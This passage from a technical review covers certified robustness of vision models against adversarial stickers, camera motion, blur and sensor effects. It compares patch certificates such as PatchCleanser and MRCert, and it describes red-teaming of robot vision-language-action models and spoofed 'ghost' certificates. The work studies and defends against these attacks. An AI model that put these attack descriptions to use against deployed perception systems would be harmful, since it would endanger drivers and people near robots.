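*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) covers all six pose numbers by replacing the neural network with a direct calculation of the camera's pose from a picture of a known flat target, such as the number painted on a runway. Before the flight, the method divides all the poses of a landing into boxes and computes which pixels the target could cover for each box. When a picture arrives, it discards every box that is inconsistent with the picture and narrows down the rest. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using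 Geometric Generative Models* (2026) also starts from a known flat target, but builds the geometry into a network whose parameters come from the coordinate formulas instead of training.

For a runway marked "30", Ladner and colleagues used 5,979 boxes and prepared them in just under two hours. In all 100 simulated pictures, the computed region contained the true pose, and it filled on average 0.16% of the space of possible poses. Each picture took about three seconds.

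They also tested the method on 138 real images of a slow-moving-vehicle sign, taken with an event camera, a sensor that responds to changes in brightness and is good at detecting edges. The computed region contained the true pose for every image. After simple noise removal, the region covered 1.17% of the possible poses on average.

The method needs so few boxes because the target is a handful of flat black and white shapes, and it doesn't have to follow every pixel's effects through a network. The guarantee assumes that the target is clearly visible and that noise affects no more than a set number of pixels and never erases an edge. For the real images, Ladner and colleagues set that number to 1% of the pixels after examining the data. Snow or a sticker over part of the sign's edge would break the last assumption, and the method might then discard the box that contains the true pose.

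## Certifying against anything placed in one region of the image

Proofs through a renderer cover the surfaces in the scene model, so they do not cover a sticker that the model lacks. A patch certificate covers the sticker because it guarantees that the system's answer stays correct whatever pixel values appear in one region of the image. The region can be anywhere, but it must be no larger than a stated size.

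An assessor with such a certificate doesn't have to simulate the sticker's ink, gloss or texture, or the light on it, because the perturbation set contains every possible appearance. The proof needs no three-dimensional model, and its result doesn't depend on chance.

The best-known method is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021). Most earlier patch certificates required special networks that look at small areas of the image separately, and the best of these classified only about 55% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. PatchCleanser works with any classifier and runs it on many copies of the image with different parts blanked out. As with smoothing, the guarantee applies to the whole procedure, not to the network alone.

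### Two rounds of masks

Suppose an image has 6 × 6 pixels and a sticker covers at most 2 × 2 of them. Each mask blanks out a 3 × 3 square. Along each side of the image, the masks cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6, which gives nine masks in all. Any two neighbouring pixels along a side lie inside at least one of these ranges, so at least one mask hides the sticker completely, wherever it is. In general, if neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and the sticker is p pixels wide, the masks must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

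Suppose the sticker is in the top left corner of a stop sign and makes the network answer "45 mph". Only the top left mask hides it. The network may then answer "stop" under that mask and "45 mph" under the other eight, so a simple vote would give the wrong label. PatchCleanser uses a second round of masks to settle the disagreement:

1. Apply each of the nine masks in turn. If the network gives the same label every time, return that label.
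2. Otherwise, take each mask that produced a minority label, keep it in place, and add each of the nine masks as a second one. If all nine results match the minority label, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

In the example, the top left mask has already removed the sticker. The network still outputs "stop" whichever second mask is added, so the procedure returns "stop".

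The guarantee requires a check on the clean image x, whose correct label is y. The network f must satisfy

f(x with masks m and m′) = y for every pair of masks m and m′

The two masks may be the same, so nine masks give 45 combinations. If the network passes all of them, no sticker of the stated size can make the procedure return a wrong label:

- In step 1, one of the nine masks hides the sticker. The masked image is then identical to a masked clean image, which the network labels correctly. If all nine labels agree, they must therefore all be correct.
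- In step 2, one of the nine second masks hides the sticker, so at least one of the nine results is correct. If they all agree, the label they share is correct.
- In step 3, suppose the majority label were wrong. The mask that hides the sticker would then have produced a minority label, and that label would have passed step 2, so the procedure would never have reached step 3.

The proof doesn't refer to the sticker's content. It holds against an attacker who knows the network, the masks and the procedure.

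### Certified accuracy on photographs and signs

On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues used 36 masks to certify against a 32 × 32 pixel sticker, which covers 2% of a 224 × 224 image. Their procedure classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the network alone, and its certified accuracy was 62.1%. The best earlier method certified 26.0%. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a 64 × 64 sticker and to 20.5% for a 112 × 112 sticker, which covers a quarter of the image.

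The masks have to be much larger than the sticker. With 36 masks, the formula above gives a width of 64 pixels for a 32-pixel sticker, so two masks can hide about 16% of the image. This is a serious problem for traffic signs, whose meaning often depends on a small symbol in the middle.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 images of German signs, with stickers covering 2.4% of the image. With a normally trained ResNet-50, it certified 4.8% of the images. To examine the cause, they tested single masks on a smaller network. A mask near the border caused errors on about 3% of images, and one over the centre on 50–59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the digits are hidden.

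To fix this, they trained the network on images with two masks already in place, often over the centre. This raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy to 60.0% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 96.1% to 93.7%. The masking procedure didn't change, so the proof still applies. However, no training can recover digits that a mask hides completely, and some signs may have nothing else that identifies them.

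Small objects cause similar trouble in full street scenes. In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) extended the method to images with several objects by treating each type of object as a separate yes-or-no question. They also used the fact that one sticker can't be in two places at once. If a sticker could hide a dog only from the bottom left of the picture and people only from the top, it can't hide both. On clean everyday photographs, average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, was 85.3%. Certified average precision was 44.9% for a sticker covering 2% of the image and nearly zero for one covering 32%.

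Speed is another obstacle. PatchCleanser took 0.67 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics card. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masks in parallel or checking only some frames of a video.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, use a single round of masks and report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a 2% sticker. Their theorems prove that a set number of masks, k, hides each possible sticker, but not that the voting rule resists an attacker. When the labels disagree, the rule returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if there is none. Suppose k is six, and the six masks that hide the sticker all give "stop". If one other mask also gives "stop" and the many remaining masks give "yield", no label appears exactly six times and the rule returns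 "yield". The 75.5% is therefore not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

### Warnings, and images that already carry a sticker

A system can certify more images if it only has to warn of an attack, without recovering the correct label. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, present such a method, HiCert. It warns if any masked copy gets a different label from the full image, or if the network has low confidence in any masked copy. It certifies a clean image if the network has low confidence in every wrong label it gives to a masked copy. If a sticker makes the network mislabel a certified image, the copy with the sticker masked gets either the correct label, which differs from the full image's label, or a wrong label with low confidence. Either result triggers a warning.

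For a sticker covering 2% of an ImageNet image, HiCert reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1. Its weakness is that an attacker can trigger warnings on purpose, which Xiang and colleagues point out is true of detection methods in general. A guard can respond to a warning at a checkpoint, but a driverless car needs some other safe response.

PatchCleanser's certificates are also limited in use because an assessor computes them from clean test images with known labels, while a car receives an image that may already contain a sticker. The car could instead check that every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked image. But if the sticker has fooled the network, the mask that hides it changes the label and the check fails. PatchCleanser may still return the correct label, but the car can't certify it.

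The method in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) can certify some of these images by using up to four masks. For an attacked image, it searches for one mask after which no three further masks change the label. The resulting certificate covers every image that differs from the received one by a single sticker. If the received image contains at most one sticker of the stated size, the clean image is among those covered, so the label is the one the car would have obtained without the attack. That label is still wrong if the system misreads the clean sign.

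The table compares MRCert with PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, on ImageNet. The last row comes from a test on 500 photographs and covers those on which an actual attack had fooled the unprotected network.

| Images correct and certified | PatchCURE, 16-pixel sticker | MRCert, 16-pixel sticker | PatchCURE, 32-pixel sticker | MRCert, 32-pixel sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 63.5% | 57.8% | 53.4% | 39.5% |
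| Successfully attacked images | 0% | 35.1% | 0% | 24.8% |

MRCert thus certifies fewer clean images so that it can certify some attacked ones. A stricter test on clean images identifies those that would keep their certificate after any single-sticker attack. In that test, 38.7% of images passed for the 16-pixel sticker and 15.6% for the 32-pixel one.

### Verifying the network without masks

*Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) certifies the original network instead of a masking procedure. The method divides the image into fixed groups of four pixels and lets the attacker change one group by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. Exact verification has to determine which group the attacker picks, which is slow. A faster version lets the attacker change every group, as long as the distances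 add up to no more than ε. This includes every attack on a single group, so a proof of robustness to the larger set of attacks also covers the original set. The method also replaces the network's exact equations with looser ones that a standard solver can handle.

The method verified 91 of 100 handwritten digits, compared with 70 for the best existing verifier, which was designed for changes across the whole image. The network had only two hidden layers of 20 units, and each proof ruled out one chosen wrong label.

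The 91% doesn't apply to arbitrary stickers. In this test ε was 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Turning four black pixels white is a change of length 2, which is twenty times as large. A sticker that crosses the boundary between two groups is also outside the set. Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that fixed groups may not match real stickers, but say an assessor can choose groups to fit the places where an attacker could put one.

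### From centimetres to pixels

Patch certificates state the size of the sticker in pixels, while an attacker chooses it in centimetres. For a sticker facing the camera, the conversion is

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × physical width / distance

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 20 cm sticker spans 20 pixels at 10 m and 40 pixels at 5 m. An 11-pixel blur kernel adds five pixels on each side, so the same sticker affects 50 pixels at 5 m, and a certificate for a 40-pixel sticker would no longer apply.

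The certified size therefore sets a minimum distance from the sign, below which the sticker appears too large for the certificate to cover. If the network received the camera's pixels unchanged, a certificate for 32 pixels would cover the 20 cm sticker at 6.25 m or farther, or at about 9.1 m or farther with the blur.

Many systems instead crop the picture to the sign and resize it, which removes most of the effect of distance. Suppose the sign is 75 cm wide and exactly fills a crop 128 pixels wide. The 20-pixel sticker in the tests by Saxena and colleagues then corresponds to 11.7 cm on the sign. Before blur, a 20 cm sticker spans 34 pixels at any distance, so the certificate never covers it. Blur now matters more when the sign is far away, because it is wider relative to the sign. The blurred sticker spans 43 pixels at 5 m and 51 at 10 m. A sticker might also shift the crop, which would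 change pixels outside the sticker and invalidate the proof.

Xiang and colleagues accept that underestimating the sticker's size undermines the guarantee, and recommend a cautious estimate. When they assumed four times the true area, clean accuracy hardly changed, and certified accuracy fell gradually but remained above that of earlier methods. Shape matters less, because a mask that hides a rectangle also hides anything that fits inside it. They certified 49.8% of a sample of 500 ImageNet images against every rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, however long and thin, compared with 68.2% for a square of that area.

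Even if the stated sticker size is correct, the certificate covers only one clean picture of the sign. An assessor could render the sign without stickers at many distances and in different light, then count every uncertified picture as a failure. The Clopper–Pearson formula would then give an upper bound on the share of views in which a single sticker of the stated size could cause an error. At a certified accuracy of 60%, however, that bound would be above 40%.

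### Attacks that reach beyond one region

The proofs assume that every pixel outside the region stays the same, as Zhou and colleagues state for HiCert. Projected light that falls on only a small part of the sign meets this condition, because the region's content can be anything. A shadow across the whole sign violates it, as does a change to the lens that affects the entire picture. None of the masking methods here certifies against these attacks, so an assessor would need a separate certificate for them.

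Masking also cannot certify against a pattern that covers the whole object, such as the one on the 3D-printed turtle or a poster pasted over a sign. Any mask large enough to hide the pattern hides the object too, leaving the network nothing to recognise. PatchCleanser's accuracy on clean photographs fell to 0.1% with masks made for a sticker of 192 × 192 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

Attacks with several stickers are a more practical concern, since Eykholt and colleagues used more than one on a real stop sign. Lyu and colleagues note that their masks cover several stickers only if the stickers are close together. Xiang and colleagues defend against K stickers more generally by having PatchCleanser use every combination of K masks in each round. Certification then requires the clean image to keep its label under every combination of 2K masks. With two stickers that each cover 1% of the image,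 this method certified 45.8% of the 500 ImageNet images, compared with 63.2% for one sticker covering 2%.

With 36 masks, the number of combinations to check grows from 666 for one sticker to 82,251 for two. The method also quickly becomes ineffective as stickers get larger. In the tests of MRCert, PatchCURE certified no images against two stickers of 48 × 48 pixels. Zhou and colleagues outline a version of MRCert for any number of stickers but leave its proof and implementation to future work.

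## Do sampled guarantees hold against an attacker who chooses the conditions?

A patch certificate covers every appearance of a sticker, but only in one image of the sign at a time. Rendering random scenes can vary the sticker, distance and weather together, but it gives only an average failure rate. Researchers disagree about how useful this average is when an attacker is trying to cause a failure.

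Suppose an attacker can print any of 1,000 sticker designs. One design always fools the model, and the other 999 never do. An assessor who draws designs uniformly at random will correctly estimate a failure probability of about 0.1%, but the attacker prints the one design that works and succeeds every time. The earlier rule for changing distributions gives the same answer, because choosing one design makes it 1,000 times as likely as under uniform sampling, which raises a bound of 0.1% to 100%.

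This objection concerns guarantees in which the conditions themselves are random. Smoothing is exempt because, although it uses random samples, it certifies against every change within a radius. Zhao's (2025) survey of research on failure probabilities, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, therefore groups smoothing with the worst-case methods.

### Random and chosen conditions in a robot simulator

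In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) compared random and chosen conditions for models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In a simulator, they laid an ordinary picture, such as a QR code, on the robot's table. A search program tried about 500 positions for the picture without access to the model's internals. On one set of ten tasks, the model UniVLA failed 5% of the time both without the picture and with it in random positions, but 60% of the time with it in positions from the search.

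The harmful conditions can also be very specific. For another model, π0.5, the search found a narrow range of object rotations that made it fail in 98% of trials on one set of tasks. When Liu and colleagues made this range ten times as wide, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as for random rotations. Some of the rotations may have made the task impossible for any robot, which would exaggerate the model's weakness. This concern hardly applies to the picture on the table, which didn't cover the objects.

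The difference in failure rates between random and chosen conditions also depends on what the attacker changes. Averaged over four sets of tasks, π0.5 failed in 5% of trials with random lighting and 12% with chosen lighting. It failed in 12% with a random picture on the table and 46% with a chosen one. An assessor therefore can't estimate the failure rate under attack by multiplying the random failure rate by a standard factor.

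### A claim with two levels

Few attackers control everything. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign chooses its design and position, but not the weather or the distance from which each car sees it. Write a for the attacker's choices, A for the set of available choices, w for the other conditions and W for their distribution. A realistic claim is then

max over a in A of P over w∼W of [ f(R(a, w)) ≠ y ] ≤ p

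This means that no available sticker makes the model fail in more than a share p of the other conditions. In the example with 1,000 designs, the left side is 100%. If the best design worked only in fog, which occurred 2% of the time, the left side would be 2%.

The maximum comes first because the attacker has to print the sticker before knowing the weather. An attacker with a projector can change the pattern for each passing car, which calls for a stronger claim:

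P over w∼W of [ f(R(a, w)) ≠ y for some a in A ] ≤ p

Suppose one pattern works only in sunshine and another only under cloud, and each kind of weather occurs half the time. A sticker's pattern is fixed, so it succeeds at most 50% of the time. A projector can switch patterns to match the weather, so it always succeeds.

The assessor also has to decide which conditions belong in a. Daylight on a public road belongs in w, but in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) the attacker installs a lamp in a robot's workspace and searches for the most harmful settings, so those settings belong in a. The attacker's choices can also affect W. If the attacker picks a sign just after a bend, every car first sees it from nearby, so the assessor should include the location in a or use the distribution for the worst location.

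Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generalize this idea in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*. They replace the single distribution with a set of distributions and take the highest failure probability in the set. They prove that this probability is at least as high as under any one distribution in the set, and no higher than the worst-case failure rate. If the set contains every distribution, including those that always produce the same perturbation, it equals the worst-case rate. The two-level claim corresponds to a set in which the attacker's choices can have any distribution and the distribution of the other conditions is fixed.

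Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate the highest failure probability by training a mixture of Gaussian distributions to produce harmful pixel changes. This gives a more cautious estimate than a fixed distribution would. They acknowledge that a worse distribution may exist outside the mixtures they search, so the estimate isn't a guarantee.

The table shows what the methods described so far can contribute to a two-level claim.

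| Method | Worst case over | Average over |
|---|---|---|
| Counting errors in random renders | Nothing | All the conditions drawn |
| Camera motion smoothing | Camera movements within the radius | Nothing |
| Bounds through the renderer | All poses or scene changes in a range | Nothing |
| Patch certificate for one picture | Content and position of one region | Nothing |
| Patch certificates for random renders of a clean sign | Content and position of one region | Distance, weather and other rendered conditions |

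The last row covers both levels. It supports the stronger claim for a projector that lights only one region, because each certificate holds whatever that region contains. The drawback is a high bound on the failure rate.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) uses a two-level search that proposes object and camera poses for a robot task, then runs the model in each environment to estimate its failure rate. It also adjusts that rate for whether the task is feasible, which addresses the problem with impossible rotations. Such a search can find harmful conditions, but it can't rule out worse ones.

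### PROSAC

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical test to a search over attack settings. The assessor chooses an attack program and fixes its budget, the largest pixel change it may make. The program also has settings λ, such as the number and size of its search steps. For each λ, the risk R(λ) is the probability that the model labels a random image correctly but mislabels the attacked version. The assessor is interested in R*, the highest risk over all settings.

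A model is (α, ζ)-safe if it passes a test that has at most a probability ζ of accepting a model whose R* is above α. In the terms used so far, α is the limit on the failure probability and 1 − ζ is the confidence level.

The test runs the attack on n images at each setting and counts the successes. It then computes a p-value, p(λ), which limits the chance of so few successes if R(λ) were above α. The overall p-value is

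p* = max over λ of p(λ)

and the model passes if p* ≤ ζ. Feng and colleagues used α = 0.10, ζ = 0.05 and 1,000 ImageNet images. With these values, their formula allows up to about 80 successful attacks at the worst setting.

The confidence level doesn't have to become stricter as the number of settings grows. If R* is above α, at least one setting has a risk above α. The model can pass only if the test for that setting gives the wrong result, which happens with probability at most ζ. The same reasoning can reduce the number of renders needed to certify ten groups of rendered conditions. The earlier figure of 6,900 error-free renders per group supports a separate claim about each group. If one error in any group fails the whole model, about 4,600 per group are enough.

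Running an attack at every setting is slow, so Feng and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which picks the next setting to try based on the results so far. The search may miss the worst setting, so their theorem requires a threshold stricter than ζ. However, the theorem gives the size of this correction only up to a constant factor, so an assessor can't calculate the exact threshold from it. An assessor with a short list of settings can avoid the problem by testing them all.

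They applied the method to nine image classifiers and four attack programs, one of which they ran with two measures of pixel change. Larger networks did better than smaller ones of the same type, and vision transformers did better than ResNets. Training on attacked images also helped, but it lowered accuracy on clean images. That loss affects how to interpret the test, because R(λ) counts only images that the model first labels correctly. A model that mislabels every clean image has a risk of zero and would pass, so an assessor should report accuracy on clean images alongside the result.

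The guarantee covers only the named attack, because the maximum is over the settings of one program. Another program may find errors that the first misses at every setting, a limit that Mu and Lim describe for attack tests in general. The four programs in the PROSAC experiments change pixels directly, so the results don't cover stickers or lamps.

An assessor could adapt the test by replacing the attack settings with a list of stickers and rendering each one in random weather and at random distances. This would establish the two-level claim for that list. With a failure limit of 1% and 99% confidence, each sticker would need 459 error-free renders, or 459,000 for a list of 1,000 stickers. But a colour sticker of only 20 × 20 pixels has 1,200 colour values, so a list can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible designs. An attacker who optimises a pattern will almost certainly produce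 one that isn't on the list.

### What sampling misses and what proofs leave undecided

Some experiments report both sampled and certified results for the same scenes, which gives a rough idea of how much sampling misses. The sampled results measure empirical robust accuracy, not failure probability.

Ji, Li and colleagues report both figures for their proofs through a renderer. The table's first five rows are for a classifier, with the camera circling the object, and the last row is for a detector, with the camera moving in a straight line.

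| Object and type of scene | No error in sampled views | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splats | 96.0% | 74.5% |
| Car, splats | 96.3% | 76.7% |
| Truck, splats | 71.8% | 31.9% |
| Airplane, radiance field | 25.6% | 22.8% |
| Car, radiance field | 75.9% | 42.1% |
| Truck, radiance field (detector) | 100.0% | 71.0% |

For the splat airplane, the difference is 21.5 percentage points, or about 13,500 of the 62,832 intervals. Each of these intervals either contains an error that the sampled views missed or is safe but has bounds too loose to prove it.

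Loose bounds are probably the main reason. Each interval covers only about 4 mm of camera movement, so an error that sampling missed would have to be confined to part of those 4 mm. In a separate test that moved the camera 2 m past the same airplane, the average gap between the lower and upper colour of a pixel was 0.41 according to the bounds, but only 0.15 in sampled views. This evidence is indirect, because the camera moved much farther than it does within one interval, and sampling could have missed some of the variation in that test too.

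A direct test would divide each undecided interval into smaller parts, compute new bounds for each part, and search the parts that remain uncertified for errors. If loose bounds are the cause, most parts should become certifiable. If an interval contains a real error, the part around it will stay uncertified however small it gets, and the search is more likely to find the error there. At the original speed of about one second per interval, dividing all 13,500 intervals into ten parts each would take about 41 hours. A random sample of 300 intervals would take about an hour and, if the test settles nearly all of them, would estimate the share due to each cause to within about six percentage points.

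For camera motion smoothing, the tested and certified accuracies are closer together. Hu and colleagues tested movement along the depth axis on a smaller network, ResNet-18, as well as the ResNet-50 described earlier. After training on moved views and smoothing, ResNet-18 classified 83.3% of the test views correctly at all of 5 tried camera positions and 81.7% at all of 100. Its certified accuracy was also 81.7%, which leaves no gap to explain, although there is a small chance that a certificate is false.

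Among networks trained on moved views, the largest gap was for ResNet-50 with sideways movement. With 5 positions, 82.5% of the views had no error, and with 100 positions, 80.0% had none. Certified accuracy was 70.8%, which is 11 of the 120 views fewer than the result with 100 positions. Going from 5 to 100 positions reduced the number of views without an error by three, so an even finer search might find a few more errors.

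With smoothing, such a gap has two further causes. The number of random views is limited, which raises the share of matching labels needed from about 84% to 87%. The theorem also assumes the worst-case arrangement of the classifier's errors, which the actual network may not have.

An assessor could separate these causes by running the certificate again with 100,000 random views for each of the 11 test views. Any test views that pass this time had too few samples before. For the rest, the assessor could check about 1,000 camera positions, one every 0.1 mm across the 10 cm range. With 1,000 votes at each position, this takes about a million network runs per test view. Any error would show that the original 100 positions had missed a failure. If there were no errors, the likely explanation would be the theorem's cautious assumption.

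These comparisons all vary one camera parameter at a time. A hundred evenly spaced positions cover a 10 cm line at intervals of about 1 mm, but covering six pose parameters with a hundred values each would take a trillion combinations. The close agreement along one axis is therefore weak evidence of how well sampling would find a harmful sticker design, which has far more parameters.

### Certificates for manipulated images

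A valid worst-case certificate can also accompany a wrong answer. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that smoothed classifiers mislabelled them and certified the wrong label. The changes were hard to see, and the certified radius was sometimes larger than the original photograph's. Earlier research had produced these "spoofed" certificates with larger changes.

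The certificates were correct. If the attacker has moved an image by less than the certified radius, its label is the same as it would have been without the attack. The certificate guarantees nothing about the original image if the attacker has moved it farther, and the system can't determine which has happened because it receives only the altered image.

Vo and colleagues therefore urge caution in treating a certificate as evidence that a label is correct. Their results show that it is unsafe for a car to trust a sign reading just because its certificate has a large radius. The results don't undermine certified accuracy on a test set, where the assessor knows the correct labels and starts from clean images. The study used pixel changes, but smoothing over camera motion has the same problem when someone has altered the sign.

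### The case for random conditions

Researchers who favour sampling can reply that worst-case proofs cover too little. The airplane proof took 19 hours for one angle, and each extra parameter multiplies the time. None of the proofs covers rain, glare, dirt and a worn sign together, although a car may encounter all four in one afternoon. Random rendering can include them all without more samples.

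Zhao also argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary where nobody is attacking the system, especially for large models, and that an acceptably low risk is enough for safety. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly argues for robustness to most perturbations instead of all, because training against the worst case tends to be overly conservative. Control theory and the analysis of algorithms have made similar moves from worst-case to high-probability guarantees.

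Random failures can also do more harm in total than attacks. Suppose attackers tamper with one sign in a million and always succeed, while ordinary conditions make the model misread one sign in 10,000. The ordinary failures are then 100 times as common, so an assessor who considered only attacks would miss most of the errors.

However, this comparison assumes that attacks stay rare and do no more harm than other errors. An attacker can choose the junction where a missed stop sign is most dangerous, and one successful design may work on every car with the same software. Attacks may also become more common once a design is public. An assessor therefore can't derive a reliable distribution from past attack rates.

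Improving a model's average robustness doesn't necessarily protect it against attackers either. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which training on random perturbations made failures under such perturbations less likely but left worst-case robustness near zero. A model trained this way could do well in a test with random conditions and still fail against almost any competent attacker.

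The two-level claim reduces the conflict because the worst-case part only has to cover what the attacker controls. An assessor can use proofs for the attacker's few choices, such as the content of one region, and sampling for the weather, distance and light.

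## Lens, blur and sensor noise: the missing part of the argument

Every certificate for physical conditions depends on the function R that turns those conditions into an image. In most of the methods described so far, R models a pinhole camera, an idealised camera in which all light enters through a single point and exposure is instantaneous, so every surface is sharp. Hu and colleagues use the pinhole formula for camera motion smoothing, and Habeeb and colleagues use it for interval images. Durand and colleagues add lens distortion, but only of a known amount.

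A real camera has a lens opening a few millimetres wide, an exposure of several milliseconds and a noisy sensor, and software processes the picture before a network receives it. These factors can greatly affect how well the network performs. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. With motion blur, the models kept on average 46% of the success rate they had on clean images, with individual models ranging from 2% to 69%. With defocus, the range was 23% to 68%.

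### From the lens to the stored file

A lens bends straight lines, most visibly near the edges of a wide-angle picture. The standard model of this distortion moves a point at distance r from the image centre to

r′ = r · (1 + k₁r² + k₂r⁴)

where calibration supplies k₁ and k₂. With known coefficients, the distortion is a fixed rearrangement of the picture, and a verifier can handle it. If the coefficients vary with temperature or from one camera to the next, each pixel's colour becomes a curved function of k₁ and k₂. The Lipschitz method for camera movements should be able to enclose such a function, but Durand and colleagues keep the coefficients fixed.

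Aberrations spread each point of light into a blur described by the point-spread function. The usual model is a convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using a grid of weights called the kernel. Real lenses need a different kernel in the corners than in the centre, but as long as the weights are fixed, each blurred pixel is a weighted sum of the original pixels, which verifiers handle exactly.

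Defocus spreads each point over a disc. Its width in pixels is about

F · A · |1/d − 1/s|

where F is the focal length in pixels, A the width of the lens opening, d the distance to the object and s the distance at which the lens is in focus. Suppose F is 2,000 pixels, A is 4 mm and the camera has wrongly focused at 2 m. A sign 20 m away then has a blur of 3.6 pixels, and one 4 m away a blur of 2 pixels. Many studies use a Gaussian kernel instead of a disc, as *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) does for both defocus and motion. Verifiers can now handle one kernel of variable strength for the whole picture, but not a kernel that changes with each object's distance.

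A camera that moves while the shutter is open records the average of the views along its path. For a small, steady turn, the standard blur kernel is a straight line of L pixels, each weighted 1/L. When the same camera turns at 20 degrees a second, a 10-millisecond exposure smears the picture over 7 pixels. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that this kernel completely removes some spatial frequencies, which makes the sharp image harder to recover. Verifiers can also handle kernels of this kind.

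A rolling-shutter sensor reads its rows one after another, so row i shows the scene at time t₀ + iτ, where τ is the delay between rows. If reading the whole picture takes 30 milliseconds, the same turn shifts the bottom row by about 21 pixels relative to the top one. None of the certificates described so far models this directly.

Interval images can cover both motion blur and a rolling shutter. They bound each pixel's value over every pose in a range, so the pixel stays within its bounds even if each row comes from a different pose in that range or the camera averages the views. If one interval covers every camera pose during exposure and readout, its certificate also holds for the blurred or skewed picture of a still scene. The 4 mm intervals in the airplane test by Ji and colleagues are too short for this, because a camera travelling at 10 m/s moves 100 mm in 10 milliseconds.

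Sensor noise has a variance of roughly ks + σ², which increases with the light level s. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a deterministic proof has to cut it off somewhere. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and with 99% probability all of them stay within 5.4 standard deviations of their means. A verifier can accept these limits as a separate range for each value. But the ranges also include patterns in which every error favours the same wrong label, which random noise practically never produces.

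Demosaicing fills in the two colours that each sensor element didn't record. The simplest method averages the nearest recorded values, and a verifier can treat it as another weighted sum. Commercial cameras typically choose which neighbours to average based on the edges they detect, and an assessor who doesn't know the rules for that choice can't encode them.

The tone curve then maps a light level s between 0 and 1 to roughly s^(1/2.2), which gives dark areas more of the available output values. A verifier can enclose this curve between straight lines, as it does for an exponential. The curve is very steep near black, so the bounds are loosest there.

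Compression comes last. JPEG describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result. Rounding makes the output jump, but it never changes a strength by more than half a step. With a step of 10 for every pattern, this limits the change in a pixel's brightness to about 35 levels out of 255. A verifier could use this limit, which is sound but very loose, since a typical change is about 3 levels.

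### A proof over blur strength

Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 0, 90 and 30. Full blurring replaces the middle one with their mean, 40. If t is the strength of the blur, from 0 for none to 1 for full, the middle pixel becomes

(1 − t) · 90 + t · 40 = 90 − 50t

This is linear in t, so existing verifiers can take it. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, apply the same idea to whole images. Let P be the kernel for full blur and I ∗ P the blurred image. At strength t the image is

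I + t · (I ∗ P − I)

The method computes I ∗ P once and places this formula in front of the network as an extra layer. The enlarged network has a single input, t, and the verifier must prove that the label stays correct for every t up to a chosen limit. If the first bounds are too loose, the verifier divides the range of t and tries again, which takes little computation because there is only one parameter.

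*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) had already noted that its exact verifier could handle convolved images, provided that the images form a union of polytopes (shapes with flat sides). The images for t between 0 and 1 form a line segment, which is the simplest case.

Brückner and Lomuscio's tests included 45 cases on three small networks that read handwritten digits, and 50 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters. The table shows the share of cases they verified across the whole range of strengths, from zero to full. Box blur gives equal weight to all the pixels in a square.

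| Kernel | Digits, 3 × 3 | Digits, 9 × 9 | ResNet-18, 3 × 3 | ResNet-18, 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 98% | 20% | 64% | 20% |
| Motion blur, horizontal | 98% | 58% | 84% | 38% |
| Motion blur, vertical | 98% | 80% | 84% | 34% |
| Motion blur, 45° | 98% | 36% | 80% | 34% |
| Motion blur, 135° | 93% | 29% | 70% | 42% |
| Sharpening | 100% | 96% | 92% | 80% |

A 9 × 9 kernel is severe for a CIFAR-10 image because it spans 28% of the image's width. Brückner and Lomuscio still verified 44 of the 45 digit cases and 46 of the 50 images against 9 × 9 box blur at one fifth of full strength. The digit networks were far more robust to long vertical motion blur than to diagonal motion blur, and averaging over directions would hide that weakness.

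The verifier settled every case in the table, either by verifying it or by finding a blur strength that causes an error. This precision is unusual for a physical effect, since proofs through a renderer leave many cases undecided. It comes from having one parameter and an exact formula. The ResNet-18 cases took about one to five minutes each on average.

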